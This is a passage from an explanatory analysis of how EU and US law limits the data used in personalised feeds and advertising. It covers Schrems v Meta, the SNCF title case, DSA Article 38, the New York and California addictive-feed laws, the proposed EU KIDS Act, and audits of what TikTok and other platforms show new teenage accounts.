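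The AI article has critics besides campaigners. Lokke Moerel, who argued in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned, thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify", as White reported.

### From collection to prediction

The table shows the video app's data at each step, assuming the app can tell its users apart. "Inside" means that the GDPR applies, including its rules on data minimisation and purpose limitation.

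| Step | Law now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app collects viewing records | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| The app trains its own model on them | Inside; needs a legal basis | Inside; legitimate interest confirmed for AI | Inside; also confirmed, with a wider right to object |
| An outside firm trains on coded records for itself | Outside if the firm cannot identify anyone | Outside if the firm cannot, even if a later recipient could | Outside if the firm cannot, until it passes them to someone who can |
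| A company stores the finished model | Inside unless the model is anonymous | Inside only if that company could identify people from it | Inside unless anonymous; EDPB to give guidance |
| The app scores a newcomer | Inside | Inside, though less clearly if the app has only a device code | Inside |

The Commission's proposal would matter most in the middle rows. A company that bought a model would only have to consider whether it could itself recover personal data from the model, not whether a better-equipped attacker could. Opinion 28/2024 requires it to consider both. The Council's position would change much less in those rows, unless the EDPB's guidance turns out to be generous.

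Companies have an incentive to describe their purposes broadly when they collect data, and none of the three versions removes it. If the app states that it collects viewing records to train recommenders for present and future users, purpose limitation prevents little, and data minimisation would then be the main limit.

For the newcomer, the difference is the legal basis. Article 88bis covers the operation of an AI system as well as its development, so the app could cite it when it uses a trained model to score someone on their first visit. Many recommenders would qualify, because the EU's AI Act mentions recommendations among the typical outputs of an AI system. An app that only counted views within a region would have to justify its use of data under the ordinary rules, even if it used the same facts about the newcomer.

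The newcomer could object to the scoring under either approach, but the app makes its first prediction as soon as they arrive, before they have a chance to object.

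## The EU court's limit on Meta's use of personal data for advertising

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought a lawsuit in Austria against Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. Unlike the Austrian Post case, it centred on data minimisation. The EU's highest court ruled that a social network may not use everything it obtains about a person to target adverts at them indefinitely. The ruling followed a German case on whether Meta had any legal basis for personalising adverts.

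### The German case that came first

Meta combined data on what people did on Facebook with data on what they did on other websites and apps. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, treated this as an abuse of Meta's dominant position. The dispute led to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), better known as *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*.

Meta relied partly on its contract with users, because the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract. The Austrian Supreme Court summarised the CJEU's interpretation of this rule in *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025), its final judgment in the Schrems case. Processing is necessary only if it is objectively indispensable to something the company has promised the user and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Mentioning the processing in the terms of use is not enough, nor is showing that it is useful. Personalised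 content benefits users, but the CJEU doubted that a social network needs it, since the network could offer an equivalent service without it. The CJEU left the German court to check this.

This test is much stricter than the one in the experiments on shortened histories, where a record counted as necessary if the recommendations got noticeably worse without it. However, the court's test comes from the rules on legal bases, not from data minimisation itself. A video app that offers only a personalised feed also has a better argument for necessity than Facebook, because choosing videos for each user is arguably the service it promised.

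Meta also argued that it had a legitimate interest in financing a free service, but the CJEU held that users' interests outweighed it. According to the IAPP, the court considered what users could reasonably expect, the potentially unlimited amount of data, and the feeling of being continuously monitored. The law firm Fieldfisher points out that this conclusion depended on the facts, so less extensive personalised advertising might still be lawful without consent.

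If so, a company that knows little about someone can more easily justify targeting them. An app that uses a newcomer's region, phone type and time of day does not process unlimited data, and few people would feel watched by it. The newcomer may therefore have less say over the app's guess than a long-standing Facebook user has over Meta's adverts.

### What Meta collected about Schrems

Schrems filed his lawsuit in 2014. Meta was collecting data about him from Facebook and from other sites that used its tools. One of these tools is the "like" button. When someone loads a page that has one, their browser sends Meta the page's address and the time, even if they don't click the button. Tracking pixels, which are similar pieces of code, send Meta data on who has visited a site and whether they bought anything.

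Political parties, medical sites and sites for gay readers had embedded these tools. Meta's list of Schrems's activity outside Facebook included two gay dating platforms and a political party's website. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, he received adverts for an Austrian politician and adverts aimed at a gay audience. Facebook data can go back to 2004 and include information that other users entered about a person, according to *CJEU* (2024), a statement by noyb, the group Schrems founded.

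In February 2019 Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna to criticise how Meta used his data. The organisers streamed the event and later published a recording. Schrems had never mentioned his orientation on his Facebook profile. The Austrian courts therefore had to consider whether his remark allowed Meta to use the other evidence of his orientation.

The Austrian Supreme Court sent the CJEU four questions in 2021 and withdrew two of them after the CJEU's ruling in the German case. The other two were whether a platform may use all its data about someone for targeted advertising, without limits on time or type, and whether Schrems's panel remark about his sexual orientation allowed Meta to use other data about it.

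### The ruling of October 2024

In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that data minimisation prevents a company from using all the personal data it holds to target adverts "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type". This applies whether the data came from the person or from third parties, and whether the company collected them on its own platform or elsewhere.

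In the extracts that datenrecht.ch reproduces, the court held that storing users' data for targeted advertising without a time limit disproportionately interferes with their rights. On the types of data, it held separately that a company may not collect data in a general and indiscriminate way and must leave out whatever is not strictly necessary for the purpose. It also pointed to Article 25(2) of the GDPR, which requires companies to process only the necessary data by default.

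National courts must decide how long personal data may be stored, by asking whether the period is reasonably justified by the aim of showing personalised adverts. As datenrecht.ch observes, the CJEU could have left the whole balancing exercise to them, but it banned unlimited use of the data for advertising outright. The law firm Matheson stresses that targeted advertising is not illegal in itself.

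The word "and" in the ruling leaves some room for argument. A company that used every type of data but deleted it after two years could claim that the ban didn't apply because its use was limited in time. That defence seems weak, since the court objected to indiscriminate collection in its own right. But the court did not specify how long companies may use data or which types they may use, so a company has to work out for itself whether to choose two months or two years, or whether it may use location but not search history.

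According to noyb, the limit holds even when users consent, because data minimisation applies whatever the legal basis. This follows from the GDPR, which requires companies both to have a legal basis and to follow the principles in Article 5. Schrems's lawyer, Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig, concluded that Meta could use only a small part of its data pool for advertising, even for users who agree to it. The ruling supports her on the principle but doesn't set how small that part must be.

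On the second question, the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) explains that Schrems may have made his sexual orientation public at the panel, which the Austrian court had to check. Even if he had, his remark would allow Meta to process only the fact he disclosed, not other data about his orientation, such as visits to dating sites. The BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads* reported Meta's response that it does not use such sensitive data to personalise adverts.

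### The Austrian judgment that left minimisation undecided

The case then returned to the Austrian Supreme Court, which on 26 November 2025 ordered Meta to stop processing Schrems's data for personalised advertising. The court found that Meta had no legal basis for the processing. It reasoned that personalised adverts are a service to advertisers that pays for Facebook, and not part of what Facebook promises its users. The legitimate-interest argument had already failed in the German case. Since the processing was unlawful anyway, the court saw no need to examine the other alleged breaches, including data minimisation, and did not apply the CJEU's answer on that point. After eleven years of litigation, no court had decided how long Meta could keep Schrems's data for advertising or which types of data it had to leave out.

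The order on adverts applies only to Schrems. The court did not consider the choice between paying and consenting that Meta introduced in November 2023, because that came after the trial. Schrems also did not ask the court to stop Meta personalising the posts he sees, so the judgment settles nothing about feeds in general.

Schrems also won on the data from other websites. Meta had argued that it did not intend to process sensitive data because it did not separate it from ordinary data. The court followed the CJEU in rejecting this argument. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and links them to someone's account, all of the data counts as sensitive if any part of it reveals something like a political opinion. Meta may no longer use Schrems's data from other sites without his consent, except for technical data needed to display a page. This could considerably affect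 recommenders that take in every available signal and use a model to determine which ones are useful.

Schrems lost another claim, which might look closer to the newcomer's problem. He asked the court to stop Meta from using, for its own purposes and without his consent, any data about him it had obtained from third parties, such as other users or data providers. The court rejected the claim as too vague because it did not specify the purposes. Even if he had won, the order would have covered only information about him that came from others, not what Meta learned from other people's behaviour and then applied to him.

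The court also ordered Meta to tell Schrems about all the personal data it processed about him. Its online tools had shown him only what the company considered relevant and interesting for users. The court noted that personal data include information that results from processing, as well as information a company collects. Meta would therefore have to disclose a stored score for someone's interest in politics, though it could not disclose a score it had already discarded.

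### Meta's less personalised adverts

While the Schrems case continued, the European Commission was pressing Meta under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Among other duties, the DMA requires the largest online platforms to obtain users' consent before combining their data across services for advertising. From November 2023, people in the EU had to either agree to personalised adverts or pay for a Facebook subscription without them.

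In July 2024 the Commission preliminarily found that this broke the DMA. It objected that users could not choose a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service (Fortune, 2024). The Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025 and announced that July that the company still had more to do, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice*.

On 8 December 2025 the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta would offer users a new choice in January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised adverts, or share "less personal data" and see adverts with more limited personalisation. The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

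TechRadar's *Meta promises to reduce data sharing for EU users by 2026* described the new model as approved, but the Commission's own announcement only acknowledged Meta's undertaking, without formally finding that Meta complied. The Commission planned to collect evidence from Meta and others on the model's impact and on how many people chose it.

According to TechRadar, the reduced option relies on contextual targeting, which matches adverts to what a person is looking at. Someone watching a video about dieting might see an advert for a diet plan. The platform needs no history for this, and the advert needn't follow the person to the next video. However, "less personal data" can still include some. If the platform also uses coarse facts such as age, gender and location, it is using much the same kinds of data as the dieting segment.

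Data from people who chose to share everything would show the platform which kinds of people respond to which adverts, and it could use those patterns to make guesses about people who chose to share less. The choice, as the Commission described it, concerns what each user shares about themselves, and does not obviously affect what the platform infers about them from other people's data.

Advertisers may still notice a difference. The trade publication The Current's *Meta will offer EU users option of less personalized ads* raised the question of how effective the adverts would be with reduced tracking, but gave no figures. The earlier choice experiments suggest their effectiveness will vary by product, since personal details helped predict how people travelled across London but hardly improved predictions of which car they would choose. If the less personalised adverts do nearly as well as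 the fully personalised ones, users who chose them will have given Meta fewer records without becoming much harder to target.

### A railway company's question about titles

A French case concerned a single personal detail, the customer's title. SNCF Connect, which sells train tickets online, required every customer to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", partly so that it could personalise its commercial messages. Mousse, an association that defends LGBT+ people, complained to the French data-protection authority and went to court after the authority rejected the complaint.

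The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport*, published with the judgment of 9 January 2025, explains that collecting customers' titles is not objectively indispensable, particularly for personalising messages to them. Particle News reports that France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, then applied the ruling. A company may need to know a passenger's gender for a women-only sleeping compartment, but that does not justify asking everyone who buys a ticket.

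*Mousse* is closer to the newcomer's situation than *Schrems v Meta*, because it concerned one coarse fact, a person's title, rather than a history. The company used that title to assume how a whole group of people would like to be addressed. By the same reasoning, a regulator could ask why a video app needs someone's phone type to choose their first video. The app would find this harder to answer if it had to show that the phone type was indispensable, since it could show a list of popular videos instead.

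The comparison has limits. SNCF Connect loses almost nothing by writing "Hello" to everybody, whereas in the dieting example the app's estimate falls from 30% to 8% if it ignores the newcomer's region, phone type and time of day. A court might accept that difference as a reason for using those details. Removing one detail may achieve little if it can be inferred from others. For example, a shop that no longer asks for a title can often guess a customer's gender from their first name or past purchases.

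### Who gains from a limit on time

*Schrems v Meta* offers people with long records real protection against leaks and reuse of their data. Once a company has deleted its old data, it also cannot target adverts at someone because of a site they visited ten years ago. Schrems's visits to dating platforms show how sensitive such records can be, even when the person has spoken openly about their sexual orientation.

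It does much less for the newcomer, who has no old data to delete. The time limit also applies to the earlier users' records, since companies analyse these to target adverts. But patterns survive the deletion of most individual records. Suppose the video app deletes old data and keeps records for only 500 of the 2,000 earlier users in its dieting segment. If 150 of them are interested, the estimate is still 30%. Its margin of error, as pollsters calculate it, rises from about 2 percentage points to about 4, which hardly matters when the average for all users is 8%. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would lose very little accuracy.

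The limit on types of data could have more effect. If a court decided that an app may not use region, phone type or time of day to target adverts, the newcomer's score would return to the 8% average. The CJEU's wording would allow this, and *Mousse* shows that a court may examine even a single detail. But someone would have to bring a case about three apparently harmless facts, and the court would have to prefer a less accurate prediction to one that uses them.

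## Laws that switch off profiling in feeds

Data minimisation affects a feed only through the data used to produce it, but several newer laws regulate the feed itself. Some let people switch off ranking that uses information about them, while others ban such ranking for minors unless a parent agrees. How much a new user gains depends on which signals each law's definition covers.

### The option that Article 38 requires

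The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that is "not based on profiling". The article uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so the option may not use personal data of any kind to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. But the platform can keep the profiled feed as its default, and an opt-out helps only those who find it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*.

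The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feed without profiling, and the apps returned them to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. On 2 October 2025, in interim proceedings, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for users in the Netherlands and to keep it on once chosen. The DSA prohibits dark patterns, which are designs that distort people's choices, and the court regarded the automatic return to the profiled feed as one. It set a penalty of 100,000 euros a day, up to 5 million euros, and Meta said it would appeal. The dispute was about reaching and keeping the option, so the judge did not need to decide which signals a feed without profiling may use.

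### What New York and California call an addictive feed

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, protect people under 18 from "addictive feeds". Both laws define these feeds by the data used for ranking, not by how hard they are to put down. New York's definition, in *§ 1500. Definitions*, covers a feed that ranks or selects users' posts, even partly, on "information associated with the user or the user's device". California's, in *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, is almost the same but also mentions information that the user provides. A feed that ranks everything by popularity can therefore fall outside both definitions, even if it is hard to put down.

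Both laws have a list of exceptions. A platform may combine them, and they allow it to use:

- information that is not "persistently associated" with the user or device and does not concern the user's "previous interactions" with other people's posts
- privacy or accessibility settings that the user selected, and "technical information concerning the user's device"
- a user's express request for particular posts or for posts by a particular account
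- search terms, although California's exception covers only terms that the platform does not keep linked to the user
- the next item in an existing series from the same source.

Private messages are also exempt, as is any ranking that a platform needs to comply with the law. California exempts requested posts and series only if audio and video do not start playing automatically. California's law also leaves out shops, review sites and cloud storage. New York's definition of media does not include audio, so a feed of podcasts would fall under California's law but probably not New York's.

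Both states allow these feeds for minors with a parent's consent. Without consent, New York lets a platform show an addictive feed only if it has used reasonable methods to establish that the user is not a minor. The state's attorney general completed the rules in July 2026, and platforms must comply from 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*). In California, *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 27001* restricts feeds only for users whom the platform knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, the platform must instead have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor to show one without parental consent.

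SB 976 has survived most of the challenges to it so far. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a case brought by a trade association of internet companies. The court blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, found the challenge to the age checks premature and refused to block the limits on feeds. The judges reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each platform builds it, so the association could not argue the point for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, and in August 2026 a federal judge refused them a preliminary injunction too. MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) reports that the platforms again asked a court for relief later that month, and that Meta said it would otherwise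 have to "fundamentally transform its services".

California has since passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for people under 16 from 1 January 2027, even with parental consent. Children under 16 may still have accounts without these features, as The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) explains.

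### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to it before it can become law. The proposal uses the term "addictive design", as does the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) say in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term has never before appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text.

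*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two articles of the Act that deal with recommender systems. Article 6 would stop people under 15 from opening their own accounts on any social network or video platform that has at least one of five risk features: a recommender system based on profiling, as the GDPR defines it; a recommender system that shows content from outside the user's existing connections; live streaming to an open audience; contact with strangers; and design that encourages constant use. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds.

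Article 10 would require platforms to give most weight to explicitly stated preferences in feeds shown to anyone under 18. Platforms would have to switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals, and could not use personal data from outside the service. They would also have to avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including content that becomes risky through repetition. The words "by default" suggest that a 16-year-old might be able to switch the engagement signals back on.

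The distinction between implicit and explicit signals comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms to protect minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate the two. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines* gives watch time and click-through rates as examples of implicit signals, and notes that a platform may still use them if it has assessed that this is in minors' best interests. The guidelines are not binding, and in November 2025 the European Parliament asked for better protection from profiling and engagement-based recommendations. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the KIDS Act would turn some of the guidelines into binding rules, which would protect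 every user by default except those whom the platform had established to be over 18.

### Five signals under four definitions

The table shows whether a platform may use each signal to rank a feed. In the DSA column, the user has chosen the option without profiling. In the New York and California columns, the platform treats the user as a minor and has no parental consent. The last column applies Article 10 of the KIDS Act proposal.

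| Signal | DSA Article 38 option | New York | California SB 976 | KIDS Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide popularity | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but a risk feature under Article 6 |
| Country and language | Doubtful | Allowed if not stored | Allowed if not stored | Probably allowed |
| Device type | Probably banned | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Watch time in this session, no account | Banned | Banned | Banned | Off by default |
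| A topic the user chose | Probably allowed | Banned if saved | Banned if saved | Allowed and given priority |

The simplest feed without profiling ranks videos by worldwide popularity, which requires no information about the user. But Article 6 of the KIDS Act would treat this feed as a risk feature, because it shows videos from outside the user's connections. A platform could therefore stop all profiling and still have to refuse 14-year-olds their own accounts.

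It is harder to decide whether using someone's country or language counts as profiling under Article 38. An app that uses someone's language to avoid showing them videos they can't understand is hardly evaluating their personality. An app that ranks videos by popularity in their country is using a fact about them to guess what they will like, as in the dieting segment but with a much larger group. That is profiling on the strict wording of the GDPR, but a regulator might tolerate it because a national list reveals very little about any one person.

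In New York and California, the exception for information not persistently linked to the user applies if an app works out the user's country from the internet address at each visit, uses it and then discards it. The exception doesn't apply if the app saves the country in the user's account. A saved language choice might still qualify as an accessibility setting or as technical information about the device, but neither law mentions language.

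The laws differ most on device type. Both American laws exempt technical information about a device, whatever the platform uses it for. The exemption is presumably meant to let an app send a video in the right format, but its wording would also let the app infer an owner's tastes from an expensive phone. Under Article 38 the purpose matters, because guessing an interest in dieting from someone's phone evaluates that person and choosing a video format doesn't. The KIDS Act's rule on engagement signals would not cover device type, since it isn't behaviour, but Article 10 also includes a general duty not to exploit a minor's vulnerability, and that duty might apply.

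New York and California ban the use of watch time even from a single session, and even if the user has no account and the app deletes the record afterwards. Their exception for information that isn't stored also requires that the information doesn't concern previous interactions with posts. A video that someone finished a minute ago is a previous interaction in the ordinary sense, though a platform could argue that "previous" means previous visits. Article 38 also rules out using this watch time, because the app must link it to a particular phone to use it, and the EDPB regards people as identified when a company tells them apart by device codes.

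The absence of an account matters more for enforcement. Until 2027, California's limit applies only if the platform knows that the user is a minor, and it will often know nothing about the age of a visitor without an account. The age limit in Article 6 of the KIDS Act covers only accounts, as the media-law scholar Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Only the general design duties, including the rule on engagement signals, would protect visitors without an account. These duties apply unless the platform has established that the visitor is an adult.

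The oddest result concerns topics that users choose themselves. Someone who ticks "gardening" has told the platform what they want, and the KIDS Act would give that choice the most weight. New York and California exempt requests for particular posts or accounts, and New York adds pages and groups, but neither law mentions topics. If the app saves the choice, it becomes information linked to the user, and the app may not use it to rank posts without parental consent. Without that consent, a teenager could follow gardening accounts or search for gardening, but could not save it as an interest. Article 38 probably allows a chosen topic, provided that the app shows gardening videos and doesn't also infer that the user would like cookery.

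If the newcomer whose segment raised their dieting score from 8% to 30% were 15, the app could still use region, phone type and time of day to rank their feed in New York and California, provided it did not store the region. Time of day is not information about the user, and phone type has its own exception. Article 10 of the KIDS Act would probably allow this too. A strict reading of Article 38 would return the score to 8%, but only for a user who had found and chosen the option.

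### The loop these laws interrupt

The case for these laws is much stronger after the first video. Finishing one dieting video raised the newcomer's score to 63%. If each further video is equally good evidence, the score reaches 87% after the second and 96% after the third. A user who started at the 8% average would reach 85% after the same three videos. The starting guess soon matters much less than the loop in which the app shows a video, records the reaction and chooses the next one. All four definitions cover that loop, although Article 38 does so only for people who opt out.

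Watch time is also a poor guide to what people want. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may finish every dieting video and wish they had seen none of them. A system that learns from watch time will treat this as strong interest and correctly predict that the person will keep watching. The KIDS Act would give priority to stated preferences, which would at least let such a person ask for something else.

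European regulators have begun to act on this concern under the DSA. Galissaire reports that the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported in November that the EU had told the company to change its For You feed. The case was not about data minimisation and did not depend on how much data TikTok had stored.

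### Popular videos can be harmful too

A fair criticism of these definitions is that they still let a feed show children a harmful video because it is popular. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at a June hearing on SB 976, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. Dangerous challenges spread partly because many people watch them, so a feed ranked by worldwide popularity might have shown her the same video.

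Supporters can reply that popularity ranking is bad at finding an individual's weaknesses, since it can't respond to one girl watching such videos to the end by showing her ten more. The KIDS Act would also require platforms to avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, however they selected it.

The reply is weaker when popularity is measured within a small group, such as the newcomer's segment. The American exceptions allow this kind of ranking, and none of the four definitions prevents a platform from learning patterns from adults' viewing and applying them to a minor using whatever signals remain. New York and California could prevent much of this by limiting the device exception to technical uses, such as choosing a video format.

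### Checking everyone's age

Laws that protect only minors require platforms to find out who is a minor, which means collecting more data from adults as well as children. Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have six months from the date the law applied to establish whether existing account holders were under 15, and would have to disable any account whose holder's age they could not establish. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* quotes Agustín Reyna, director of the European Consumer Organisation, as saying that age verification "would raise serious privacy and data protection concerns of its own". The technology lobby group CCIA Europe warned that data on ages, identity documents and family links would attract criminals. In *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026), the campaign group EFF argued that the draft of California's AB 1709 threatened the privacy of all Californians.

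Age checks can work against a rule meant to reduce what platforms know about children. A platform that used to guess a new user's tastes from their phone type might now also ask for a face scan or an identity document. How much it learns depends on the method. The EU's age-verification app gives users a proof of age to show to platforms, so a platform need not see the user's identity document. California limits what platforms may do with information gathered for age checks, according to a California Assembly committee summary. Such limits reduce the risk of reuse, but the information can still leak while the platform or its supplier holds it.

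Platforms could also avoid much of this age checking. SB 976 restricts only addictive feeds, so a platform that showed them to no one would not need to check ages for that purpose. New York's law works the same way. The KIDS Act would be less flexible, because a feed of popular videos from strangers would still trigger its age limit for accounts. Article 38 of the DSA requires no age check, since it gives everyone the same choice. Companies are unlikely to give up personalised feeds for adults, so most will probably check ages, though that is partly a commercial decision.

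### Whether a personalised feed is speech

In the United States, the main threat to these laws is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which posts to allow are protected expression. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing posts for a particular teenager is expression too. Judge Edward Davila disagreed when he refused to block SB 976 in August 2026. He accepted that removing self-harm videos expresses a value judgement, but thought that ranking by predicted engagement does not. A platform shows someone cat videos because its model predicts that they will watch, not because its managers think cats are good. He described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

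The metaphor suits someone with a long history better than it suits a newcomer. On a first visit the app has no record of the user's interests, so the feed reflects what other people with similar phones have watched. A platform could use this against the judge, since newspaper editors also predict what their readers will buy, and a front page is clearly speech even if the editor chose the picture because it would sell. However, an editor prints one front page for all readers and takes responsibility for it, whereas nobody at the platform has seen the newcomer's feed. Judge Davila's other ground, that the companies were "merely relying on predictive modelling", also applies to a newcomer's feed.

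Google, Meta and TikTok are now making similar arguments against AB 1709. Each sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 4 November 2026. *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's complaint compares its feeds to a newspaper's choice of stories. Meta also argues that Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts, stops California from penalising how Meta displays them. Rijo notes that many of the limits for teenagers that Meta offers as a better alternative come from a settlement it reached with California in August.

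Google puts more weight on parental choice. That argument is weak against SB 976, which lets parents consent to a personalised feed, but stronger against AB 1709, which does not. The legal scholar Calvert (2026), in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, also wants the courts to block AB 1709. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which supports regulation, warned lawmakers in June that judges would probably strike down an earlier draft, which would have banned minors from social media altogether, and that the precedent could harm later efforts to protect children. The legislature then narrowed the ban to particular features, which makes the law easier to defend. The law's definition of a personalised feed will matter in these cases, because the more a law restricts signals that users choose themselves, such as a saved interest in gardening, the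 harder it is for a state to argue that it is regulating only a machine's predictions.

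## What feeds show people they know nothing about

Under most of these laws, a platform without a user's history can still rank videos by what other people watch, and the American laws also let it use a newcomer's phone type. Outsiders can check the results by opening new accounts and recording what appears, which is called a sock-puppet audit. In published audits, testers often watched, followed or searched for something before they started recording, so many of the figures describe people with a short history rather than newcomers.

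### What TikTok says it uses

TikTok (2023) groups the signals behind its main feed, For You, under user interactions (such as likes, shares, follows and comments), video information (captions, sounds, hashtags) and device and account settings (language, country, type of device). It says the settings receive less weight. The lower weight matters less for newcomers because they have not interacted with anything, so there are few other signals to outweigh their country, language and phone type.

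TikTok also invites new users to pick interests such as pets or travel, according to a passage quoted in Social Media Today's *How TikTok's Algorithm Works, as Explained by TikTok*. Anyone who skips this step starts with a general feed of popular videos, according to Reframed's *TikTok reveals secrets of its For You Page*. If so, TikTok's cold start is close to popularity ranking, adjusted a little for country, language and device.

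Age probably matters too, since TikTok asks for a date of birth. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) cites a test by Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski in which age had the most effect, of the demographic traits tested, on the videos and adverts an account received. TikTok's own explanations for its recommendations are a weak guide to what its system uses. In another study the paper cites, many were generic ("video is popular in your country"), and some referred to things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

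### Before the first search

One of the few tests that started with almost no data about the user was of search suggestions. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness, posing as 13-year-olds, opened seven TikTok accounts in the UK. It used factory-reset phones with no search history, according to Nicolaci da Costa in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. The testers also turned on "restricted mode", which TikTok says filters out mature themes.

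Newser's *TikTok Search Prompts Expose Teens to Adult Content* (2025) reports that three of seven test accounts got sexualised suggestions as soon as the tester used the search bar. All seven reached pornography within a few clicks, but by then the testers had chosen which suggestions to follow.

Global Witness had found the problem by accident that April, and TikTok said it had acted at once. The group repeated the test with four accounts in late July and August and again found sexualised terms under "you may like", according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. TikTok then removed more content and said it had improved its suggestions.

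TikTok had almost no data about these invented children beyond an age, a country and a phone. The suggested terms most likely came from other people's searches. The testers also saw comments from other users asking what was wrong with their own suggestions, which fits that explanation. Data minimisation could hardly have helped, because there was so little data to cut. If anything, TikTok should have made better use of the date of birth.

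Seven accounts can't show how common the problem is. Even if they were a random sample of new teenage accounts, three out of seven would be compatible with a true share between about 10% and 82%. They do show that restricted mode failed, since one account would have been enough for that.

Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, tested feeds instead of search suggestions. They opened 20 accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, posing as users aged 13 or 18. They used some accounts only to scroll through recommendations and others to search. They then rated 3,000 videos by hand for harm, and most of the harm they found was of low severity.

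On YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the younger accounts that only scrolled were harmful, compared with 8.17% for the older ones. YouTube showed the younger accounts their first harmful video after about three minutes on average. Across all three platforms, accounts posing as 13-year-olds saw one within three to five minutes, and accounts posing as 18-year-olds saw one after about nine.

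One would expect the opposite from platforms that say they restrict what minors see. A possible explanation is that a stated age of 13 places an account among teenagers, who may watch more of these videos, much as region and phone type placed the newcomer in the dieting segment. But the researchers could not see how the platforms ranked videos. They also planned only two accounts for each combination of age, platform and behaviour, so a couple of unusual feeds could explain part of the gap. Scrolling also gives the platform watch times, so the later videos in each session no longer show what a newcomer would see.

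A test from May 2026 is much less informative about a feed's first guesses about a new user, because the testers had told TikTok what they wanted to see. People vs Big Tech, a campaign network, reports that testers opened four TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds in restricted mode and typed in hashtags about weight loss or depression. The first posts that appeared for "#skinny" promoted eating disorders, which is an alarming result for TikTok's search.

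### Political feeds after a little behaviour

Global Witness has also opened new accounts before elections and given each one some history before recording its feed. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, it tested TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Instagram. Each account followed the four major parties and their leaders and viewed the five latest posts from each, according to Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025). Each account's history therefore consisted of eight follows and 40 viewed posts, split evenly between the parties.

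Right-leaning posts made up 74% of the political content on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram. If the feeds had mirrored the test accounts' behaviour, each party would have received about a quarter of the party-political content. Instead, 78% of party-political content on TikTok and 64% on X favoured the far-right AfD. The eight accounts the testers followed supplied 8% of the content on TikTok and 96% on Instagram.

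The test isolates fairly well the part of a feed that doesn't come from the account's own behaviour, because the accounts' behaviour favoured no party. It does not show why the feeds tilted towards the AfD. AfD supporters may upload more videos, other users may engage with those videos more, or the company may give them more weight. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) favours engagement as the explanation, at least on X. AfD politicians' posts tended to attract more likes and retweets than other parties' posts, and X's feed promotes posts that attract likes and retweets.

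A similar test before Poland's 2025 presidential run-off found five times as much TikTok content for the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski. Global Witness pointed out that Trzaskowski's official account was more popular, with nearly a million more likes, but this is limited evidence because much of a candidate's content comes from supporters. The tilt still did not match public opinion, since Nawrocki won with just under 51% of the vote.

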